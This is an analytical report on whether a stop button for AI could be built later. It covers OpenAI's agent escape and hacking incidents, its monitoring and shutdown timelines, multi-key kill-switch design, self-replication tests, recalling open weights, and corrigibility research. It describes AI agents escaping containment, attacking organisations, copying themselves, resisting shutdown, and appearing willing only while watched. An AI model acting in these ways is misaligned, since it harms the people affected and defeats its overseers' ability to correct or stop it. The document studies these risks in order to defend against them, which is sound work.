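OpenAI described a new response system on August 18, four weeks after tracing the attack to its own agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

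The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, which starts the 30-minute deadline for identifying a false alarm. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could continue for about an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. The company has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and approve a restart.

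OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. On September 2, it told two Democratic House members that its engineers were building this, but according to The Next Web (2026), people still made the decision to shut down then.

OpenAI says the new system would have paged its team more than a day before the breach, so by July 10, nine days before the real alert. If responders had then followed the new rule, the agents would probably never have reached Hugging Face. But this was a test on a past incident, and for its investigation OpenAI had tuned its monitors to recognise behaviour it already knew had occurred. If the deployed system benefited from that tuning, the test was easier than detecting the next incident will be, since that incident may look quite different. An alert also helps only if the people reading it understand it, and OpenAI employees had already seen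 some of the activity in May.

Building the monitoring also took longer than the four weeks suggest. OpenAI had invested in similar monitoring for years, and before July it covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. The company was mainly extending a system it already had, so a developer without one should expect to need longer.

With these reservations, the episode is strong evidence against the claim that such a stop button could not be built later. It supports the too-slow reading only in that the button would come too late for the incident that prompts the work. It also suggests, but does not establish, that building later costs more. OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research while it moved work into more secure environments, but it would have paid for much of that security anyway. The extra cost came from having to stop work in the meantime.

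### The next escape, on September 20

A real test of the new system came within five weeks. An OpenAI model in training had the harmless task of identifying the author of a blog post. When its search tools returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The first was about the capital of France, and 18 more messages followed.

Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) reports that the agent received its first outside reply at 9:50. The monitoring raised its highest alert at 10:02, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. OpenAI had already installed an automatic stop for such cases, but it failed. The failure caused confusion about whether anyone should stop the run, and somebody stopped it by hand at 12:34. Under the 30-minute rule, the pause should have come about two hours earlier.

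Detection took minutes, compared with ten days in July, and the whole episode lasted under three hours. The main weakness was now in deciding to stop the system. Staff who expect a machine to act may hesitate when it doesn't, so an automatic stop can make the human backup slower unless staff have clear instructions for what to do if the automation fails. OpenAI had a written rule for this, but staff were still confused. A drill in which the automatic stop was made to fail might have revealed the problem beforehand.

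OpenAI considered the incident much less serious than the earlier ones. A delay of two and a half hours could matter more with a busier group of agents. At the average pace of the July campaign, agents could take around 400 actions in that time.

### How the companies' pauses ended

The two incidents also led OpenAI to pause parts of its work, and Anthropic paused some of its work that summer. The companies used these pauses mainly to repair their safeguards, which makes the pauses different from an emergency shutdown. Several of them involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts the model's weights based on its scores.

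| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Customer products | OpenAI restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
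| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Training resumed without internet access |

OpenAI did not bring the research model behind the July attack back into use with the others. It deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). The company had separately paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its usual tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It delayed the largest planned run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

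TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. In an August 31 post, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. They found previously unknown weaknesses, including ways to reach the live internet and to communicate across the barriers between agents. OpenAI resumed training after fixing them and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also decided to abandon the run that had escaped and train that model again from scratch.

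A developer can therefore stop its own training without having prepared a special mechanism, and can use the pause to build one. This counts against the view that building a stop button later would be too slow, provided the developer still controls the dangerous system. An 11-day pause was long enough to find and fix several weaknesses, but it would not have been long enough to redesign a data centre.

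Like Anthropic's postponed training run, these pauses are weak evidence that a company would switch off a product its customers are using. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. METR and Redwood Research had identified several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. A company under pressure from competitors has an incentive to judge its own repairs generously, so outside approval for a restart might be more useful than another way to stop.

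### Could somebody hijack the button?

A mechanism that can stop every model a company runs would also be a target for attackers. An extortionist could threaten to trigger it, and an intruder who wanted to misuse a model could disable it first. This worry became more concrete in July, when the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and might have had access to any stop controls managed from there.

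A stop button on a developer's own machines may add less risk than it seems to, because administrators can usually switch off the servers already, and so can anyone who steals their credentials. The button adds risk mainly when it puts systems that had separate administrators under a single control, or when the company opens a new channel through which outsiders can send orders.

One common safeguard is to require several key-holders to agree. This makes a false order harder to issue, but it can also delay a genuine one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one person's key, and that each person has a 90% chance of being reachable within ten minutes. If these chances are independent, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

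| Keys needed | Attacker can trigger the stop | Too few key-holders reachable |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.1% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |

Requiring two keys out of three is better on both counts than relying on a single key-holder. The calculation overstates the benefit if all three people log in through the same system, because an intruder who controls that system gets all the keys. The keys should therefore depend on separate devices and accounts, and at least one key-holder should be outside the team that runs the servers.

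Staged powers help with the delay. One engineer, or an automatic monitor, could pause a single training run, while switching off the whole service would need two keys. Most false alarms would then waste only a few hours of training. OpenAI is planning something similar, with monitoring that triggers different responses depending on severity. Staged powers also limit a subtler attack, in which somebody makes an agent behave suspiciously so that the monitor stops it, because the attacker gains little if the monitor can pause only that agent.

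Tests have to cover misuse as well as failure. A drill could include a forged order that staff should refuse, or start with an intruder controlling one key-holder's account. Gulf News argues that independent tests should also establish whether staff can restore services safely. An attacker who triggers a stop does much less damage if the company can recover in ten minutes.

These safeguards work less well when the person misusing the button has legal authority over it. The University of Surrey white paper *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that the US government has now shown it can have powerful AI models withdrawn from service, which worries countries whose infrastructure depends on them. Three key-holders at one American company would offer little protection, since a lawful order to the company would bind all of them.

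## Copies outside the developer's reach

If the developer shuts a model down, copies on other people's machines keep running. The weights are easy to copy, and nobody keeps a list of who has them. The strongest version of the argument, that a stop button would be impossible to build later, is closer to true for a model that has spread this way than for anything else people might want to stop.

People could still stop any single copy. The owner of a computer can delete its files, and police can seize a server. But it is impossible to find every copy and confirm that none is left, and one person with a forgotten hard disk can start the spread again.

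Building the button early would not solve this. A developer could publish an off switch with the weights, but it would be ordinary software that anyone running the model on their own machine could remove. In the worked model above, an early button's chance of success (e) would be as close to zero as a late one's (q), so building it now would gain nothing. People can act early to keep copies from getting out, so for weights the argument supports careful release decisions and good security much more than a button.

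### Published weights

The best open-weight models of 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies, such as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Until one of these companies publishes a model's weights, it has the same options as a closed developer. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, offer it only through its own servers for a few months, and publish the weights if nothing alarming happens.

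A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. These options are "lost permanently", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Some models barely refuse in the first place. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without objection.

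If a published model turned out to be dangerous, hosting sites could delete it and cloud providers could refuse to run it. Most businesses would probably stop using it, since they rent their computers and don't want legal trouble. These steps would reduce accidents and casual misuse, but they would do little to stop people who had already downloaded the model and meant to do harm with it, and stopping those people is the main reason for wanting a recall.

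### Stolen weights

A thief can take a model that its developer never meant to publish, including one still in testing. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that governments strengthen security to protect model weights and that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

The size of the files makes model weights somewhat easier to protect. The weights of a very large model may fill about a terabyte. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that store them to one megabyte per second, copying them out takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team a chance to notice. At one gigabyte per second, it takes 17 minutes. Such a limit is easy to set up in advance, but it doesn't help once the weights have been stolen.

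After a theft, the remaining options depend on the thief. An intelligence service would probably keep the model to itself, so there would be few copies, and the victim's government could threaten sanctions or try to sabotage the machines. A thief who posts the files online creates the same situation as a deliberate release. Meta's first LLaMA model spread in a similar way in 2023. About a week after Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers, somebody posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights kept circulating.

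### Models that copy themselves

An AI system might also copy weights to other machines without a human thief. AISI tests for the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that includes buying compute from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same tests, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

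AISI used simplified tasks in controlled settings, and thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models were better at obtaining money and compute than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI had also seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

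In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, published results on the harder part of self-replication, breaking into a machine and starting a working copy there. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) gives success rates of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 19% and 33% for two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Within 12 months the rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from zero to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

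The researchers had told the models to do this and planted security flaws in the target computers. The 81% figure is for Claude installing a copy of Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. To copy itself, Claude would first have to get its own weights off Anthropic's servers, which the experiment did not test.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks AI is nearing the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", as Landymore quotes him in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Jeff Watkins, a consultant who was not involved in Palisade's research, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not currently spread by copying itself because it needs too much hardware. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would also attract attention. Ladish is talking about the trend and Watkins about the present, so they may both be right.

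A copy that rents its compute has to keep paying for it, and stops when the cloud provider closes the account. Providers could prepare by checking who their customers are and agreeing in advance how to close a suspicious account quickly. Copies on hacked machines last until the owners notice, and defenders have to clean those machines faster than the copies spread. With today's models, stopping the copies looks slow and difficult but not clearly impossible. Success would be much less likely if a small model, which can run almost anywhere, became as capable as today's largest.

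### How long until a dangerous ability is beyond recall

Suppose a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability. If nobody steals it, people have roughly until an open-weight model reaches the same level. Several groups have estimated this lag:

| Measurement | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, same data with a stricter test | 6 months on average |
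| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks on whole networks, July 2026 | Just under 7 months for the best model |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. This definition of catching up is generous because an open model qualifies even if it is probably still slightly behind. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's gives the six-month figure. The October estimate, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

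The real gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably rated them slightly too low. AISI's earlier figure, for models released between January and September 2025, was 6 to 10 months. A range of four to eight months seems reasonable for now.

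The lag does not all count as warning time, because people have to recognise the ability before they can respond. But the developer usually has the model for a while before releasing it, which adds some time. If d is the number of months between the ability's first appearance inside the company and the model's release, g is the lag, and r is the number of months until somebody with authority recognises the danger, then the time left is:

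d + g − r

With d set at one month for illustration, the result in months is:

| Lag (g) | Recognised after 1 month | After 3 months | After 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 months | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Three months is not especially pessimistic. OpenAI took ten weeks after its agents first messaged one another to connect them with the attack on Hugging Face, even though they were its own agents on its own machines. A government would also need time to decide whom to believe.

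In two to six months, companies can fix vulnerable software, and hosting sites and cloud providers can agree on what they will refuse to carry. Diplomats can try to persuade the few companies that make the best open models to hold one back. Passing a law would usually take longer, and changing the chips certainly would. The estimate therefore suggests that most legal and hardware measures would be too slow if started later, and that a recall would be impossible once the weights are out. With a stolen model there is no lag, so people may not have time for any of these steps.

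The lag is also an average, and a particular ability could reach open models sooner, later or never. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its July result did not predict whether open models would match them. With a lag of four to eight months, an open model would have matched them between August and December. Epoch AI's October figure places GLM-5.3 near where the closed frontier was in about March or April, so it may have been close to matching them, but the figure does not show that it had.

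### Is the danger in the release or in the compute?

Supporters of open release would argue that irreversibility is also a benefit, and for many users it is a reason to choose an open model. AISI itself lists as a benefit that such models provide a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue. A British hospital that runs one on its own servers need not worry that an American company, or the American government, will withdraw it. A way to recall open weights would remove that protection.

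Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders inspect it. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including work by one of AISI's own teams, and AISI's trends report mentions wider independent scrutiny and more competition as further benefits. If three companies held every capable model, the models would be easier to stop in an emergency, but those companies and the governments with authority over them would also have a great deal of power.

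Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during July's break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Epoch AI's October tests support Papadatos, since GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on flaws in six Firefox releases before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. But browser makers can respond by shipping fixes faster, which requires no control over anyone's model.

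In principle, good enough defences would remove the need for a recall. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that open models would no longer threaten humanity's survival if defenders could stop even a superintelligent system that tried to do harm. Nobody has such defences, and the paper's title describes hardening as difficult.

Few households have the hardware to run the largest models, but a company or a criminal group can rent it. This weakens another reply, that governments should focus on compute and leave publication alone because weights are harmless without computers to run them on. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers) takes up roughly a terabyte if each one is stored in a single byte. Many data-centre AI chips have between 80 and 200 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes about six to fifteen of them, or one or two servers.

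Renting does not cost much either. AISI put the price of one attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network at roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. Smaller models need even less hardware. One of the Qwen models in Palisade's tests ran on a single high-end graphics processor and succeeded more often than a larger Qwen model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. An attacker may not need to pay for the hardware, since researchers have built a prototype worm that runs open models on the computers it infects (Clark 2026, *Import AI 467*).

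The usefulness of restricting compute therefore depends on how many copies the harm requires. If one person with one copy can do the damage, only keeping the weights private would have prevented it. If the damage takes thousands of agents working for weeks, they need a large cluster, which a government can find and disconnect. This still works after the weights are published, so the strongest reading of the argument fails for harms on that scale. The method becomes less effective as models become more efficient. Controls built into chips could extend it to smaller sites, but only those whose chips have the controls.

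### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a hostile AI had already spread around the world and threatened human survival. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and examined three that might have global reach.

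The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The effect on the AI is very uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. The pulse could wreck electricity grids that people need to survive and to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

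Shutting down the internet could keep copies of an AI from spreading and coordinating. The largest network operators could stop announcing routes for traffic, or the operators of the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, could switch those servers off. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But saved records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the domain name system. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety and industry. It would only contain the AI, and people would still have to track down the copies without the internet.

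The third option is to use other AI programs. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and remove its copies. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter under human control may be too constrained to win, but one with enough independence may become a threat itself. The vermin would ideally have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it against them.

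Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention extremely important. His study is preliminary and assumes a very capable opponent. A less capable system on a few hundred hacked machines would be much easier to remove.

He also concludes that coordination and planning before a crisis would allow responses that his assumptions rule out, such as many countries acting quickly at once, both locally and nationally. For example, physically disconnecting the internet is infeasible today partly because nobody has designed the infrastructure to allow it. This supports the too-slow reading, since countries that began negotiating during the emergency would probably still be negotiating when it ended.

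Governments can also make much more modest preparations, such as agreeing now on how to share evidence of who or what is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to identify the attacker. Arrangements for sharing such evidence would also help when the attacker is human.

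## Whether an advanced system would let itself be stopped

A rogue AI system is much harder to stop if it resists. The last resorts that Vermeer studied are so drastic because he assumes it will. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build systems that do not resist. They often write that a system "wants" or "prefers" something, but they usually mean only that it behaves as if it did.

### Why a system might resist

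Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". One is self-preservation, because a system cannot finish its task once people have switched it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine with the goal of fetching coffee. As he puts it in a passage quoted in Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the machine is intelligent enough, it will understand this, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it does not fear death.

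*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a mathematical argument by Turner and colleagues that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to avoid shutdown. In the example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Only the rooms offer further choices, so the agent will tend to enter one of them.

However, AI companies do not pick goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, which could outweigh any benefit of staying switched on. Human extinction would also defeat many of the goals a system might have. Thorstad criticises another theorem, by Krakovna and Kramár, for assuming that training gives no evidence of how a system will behave in new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably not steal an albino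 snake, even if they have never seen one, and today's models similarly apply what they have learned to new cases.

This is a good objection to the claim that resistance is inevitable, but Omohundro's "unless" already allows for it. His argument still gives developers a reason to train against resistance rather than assume it won't arise. Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, although Thorstad considers these tests too limited to show that future systems would do so when the result would be catastrophic.

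### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action that has the value U to a human. The robot tries to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what U is. It has three options:

- It can act immediately and bypass the human, which has an expected value of E[U].
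- It can propose the action and wait. If the human judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Switching off is worth 0, so the expected value is E[max(U, 0)].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring to a human who always judges correctly is never worse than the other options. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

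Suppose that the robot believes U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise:

Acting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Deferring: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot should defer, because deferring gives 6 more than acting. If it becomes 98% sure that the action is good, acting gives 9.4 and deferring gives 9.8, so the advantage of deferring shrinks to 0.4.

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then gives:

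0.98 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.05 × (−20) = 9.29

This is less than 9.4, so the robot acts without waiting. When it was only 70% sure, deferring to the same fallible human would have given 6.35, still far better than acting. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes for the human to lose her say:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot acts |
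|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that ignores its overseer is not always making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. If the robot's 98% estimate is accurate, the human does slightly better on average when the robot acts. But if the robot is overconfident and the true probability is only 70%, it gives up an expected 6.35 to get 1.

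A system in use usually learns more about what people want, and it may see its overseers make mistakes. In the game, both weaken its incentive to defer, so a system that accepts shutdown when its developer releases it might resist a year later, even if no one has changed its goals. A stop button built now might therefore not work when people need it, at least if it depends on the system's cooperation.

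Developers could try to keep the system permanently uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too much uncertainty does its job badly, and that its performance falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from. Uncertainty also may not be enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary if the human is imperfectly rational, but does not claim that it is sufficient. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each know things that the other does not. Giving either of them more information can make the AI either more or less likely to defer, so better-informed overseers do not guarantee a more cooperative system.

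### Corrigibility

The robot in the game tries to do what is best for the human. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider systems whose developers may have given them the wrong goal. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and they treat shutdown as a crude form of correction. They doubt that uncertainty would make a system cooperate. A system with the goal of maximising people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would have reason to learn the answer, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

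Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) that would make a system shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Any new systems it builds should also obey the button, and otherwise it should pursue its normal task.

A simple approach is to give the system points for shutting down when someone presses the stop button. If it gets too few points, it will try to keep people away from the button. If it gets too many, it will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose.

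A more careful approach, called utility indifference, adjusts the system's points so that carrying on and shutting down are always worth the same. If the system expects 100 points from carrying on and 10 from shutting down, it gets 90 extra points when it shuts down. It then has no reason to give up even a few points to change the chance that the button is pressed, and it still shuts down if the button is pressed. But the method has two flaws.

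- The system does not care whether the things it builds can be stopped. Suppose it writes software for construction machinery. Making the machines obey the button would take a little extra work, and the system will not do that work, because the adjustment compensates it for any points it would lose in a shutdown.
- The system may press the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so carrying on is worth 10. The adjustment makes shutdown worth 10 as well, and the system builds the arm.

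Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the second flaw, but they consider the first harder to fix. The first is also more serious for a stop button that has to last, because a system might still let itself be shut down while the programs it has written over the years keep running.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Three theorems in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that the difficulty is not limited to particular formulas. The first shows that, under certain conditions, an agent with a preference about whether its button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. The second suggests that a useful agent will often have such a preference, since an agent that distinguishes finely between better and worse outcomes will rarely value two futures exactly equally. According to the third,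 a patient agent will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. This is awkward for developers because any agent that works on long projects needs to be patient.

Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes agents that nobody has yet asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the pavement, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down might likewise change an AI system's preference, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. This is plausible, but a system that is very sure of itself, or thinks little of the people making the request, will treat the request as weak evidence. The off-switch game has the same weakness.

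Thornley's own solution is to train agents with incomplete preferences. The theorems on how rarely an agent is neutral about shutdown assume that if an agent has no preference between two options, a small improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. People's preferences don't always work this way. Someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be unable to choose when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

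Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, an agent that manages money would rather earn $200 than $100 before a noon shutdown. But it would have no preference between shutting down at noon and at midnight, however much it could earn in the afternoon, so it would spend no money to delay shutdown. Thornley argues that this would hold even for an agent with a bad goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, so developers would not have to get the goal right first.

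To train such an agent, developers would give it a lower reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length, and keep it from remembering its earlier choices. Its best strategy is then to choose the length at random. Cullen and colleagues (2026) used this approach on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid, and Thorstad reports that it worked nearly perfectly. This result does not show that the approach would work on a frontier model.

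Thorstad's main objection is the loss of performance. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five, which gives it time to collect more coins. An agent trained this way plays the short game about half the time, no matter how many coins it could collect in the long one. A company would find it hard to sell an assistant that left work unfinished so readily.

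Some critics also worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences could pay for something it could have had for free, notice the loss, and fill in the gaps. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. This seems reasonable if developers can train agents to do so.

### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. A system too weak to switch itself off would do the work, while one powerful enough to be dangerous would switch itself off.

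The system would run inside two sandboxes, one within the other. Developers would make the outer sandbox as strong as they could, but would deliberately make the inner one weak enough that a system with any worrying ability could escape it. Between the two would be a simple shutdown button. For example, developers could set up a public website and shut the system down as soon as it visited the page. A system that gained unrestricted access to the internet would then use it to switch itself off.

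Giving agents shutdown as their main goal, unlike the off-switch game, does not depend on people recognising the danger and deciding to act. It might have turned an escape like the one in July into an automatic shutdown, if the agents really had that goal.

The main difficulty is that a system that seeks shutdown but cannot reach the button has a reason to make people press it, and threatening or harming them might work. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) make a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* and think this problem is not so serious. Conitzer hopes that any system capable of such manipulation would first find an easier way to shut itself down, but this requires developers to foresee each dangerous ability and provide a way for a system with that ability to do so.

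Conitzer adds that, for this to work, abilities must not jump from harmless to dangerous between one model and the next, the system must press the button at once, and people must then stop building stronger systems. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a company whose expensive new model kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the model did some work.

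The scheme has to be in place before a system becomes dangerous. Conitzer warns that if people wait until the risk has materialised, "it may already be too late" to keep the system from preventing its own shutdown.

### A button that comes too late

Even a system that accepts shutdown may do serious damage before anyone tries to shut it down. *The “big red button” is too late* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) criticises earlier proposals for concentrating on whether the button works and ignoring how people will know when to press it. It describes an imaginary rescue robot told to report the locations of as many wounded people as possible after an earthquake. The robot learns that it can improve its results by wounding healthy people. Somebody may well switch it off once they find out, but by then it has already hurt people.

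Arnold and Scheutz want to test systems continually instead, and to keep the button only as a backup. From time to time, software running beneath the AI system would copy it into a simulated world and give the copy an ethically difficult task. If the copy behaved badly, the software would shut down both the copy and the original, ideally before the rescue robot had wounded any real people.

The method fails if the system can tell the simulation from reality. Volkswagen's engineers made cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and a capable AI system might do something similar without an engineer's help. Realistic simulations are also much harder to build for an agent that uses the whole internet than for a firewall.

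OpenAI took ten days to notice July's attacks, which supports the view that detection matters more than the stop button. Even so, stopping a system after ten days would prevent most of the harm it would otherwise cause over a month, unless it had already done something irreversible.

### Can developers add willingness after deployment?

Most of this research is about how to build a new system that will let itself be stopped. Much less of it is about changing a system that is already in use so that it will too. Whether that change is possible depends on whether the developer still controls the weights and whether the system is already working against its developer.

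If the developer controls the weights and the system does not resist, the developer should be able to train it later to accept being stopped. As with any other update, the developer would train a new version, test it and replace the old one. This would be too slow to help in an emergency that lasts hours.

Training a system to accept being stopped is much harder if it already resists correction, because it also has reason to resist further training. Soares and colleagues note that a system pursuing one goal will normally give a low score to a future in which it pursues another. It therefore has an incentive to make its programmers believe that it already has the goal they intended. Thornley warns that agents might start working against their developers midway through training, and that people cannot check whether an agent has learned the right lesson. More training might then produce a system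 that is willing to stop, or one that only appears willing while people are watching, and its developers might not be able to tell which.

In that case it seems safer to shut the system down and train a successor, either from scratch or from a version that predates the problem. OpenAI started from scratch after September's escape, but it had to stop the run first, so this option depends on being able to shut the system down without its consent. If the system can already prevent its shutdown, training a successor that accepts shutdown does not remove the old one.

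None of this helps with copies outside the developer's reach, whose owners could also train the willingness out again.

Developers therefore have to make a system willing to be stopped before it has both a reason to resist and the ability to hide its resistance or escape, and that deadline is not the day of release. After that point, making the same system willing could be impossible, and replacing it could take too long. Nobody knows how to recognise the point reliably, which is a strong reason to start the training early, while people can still switch the system off if the training fails.

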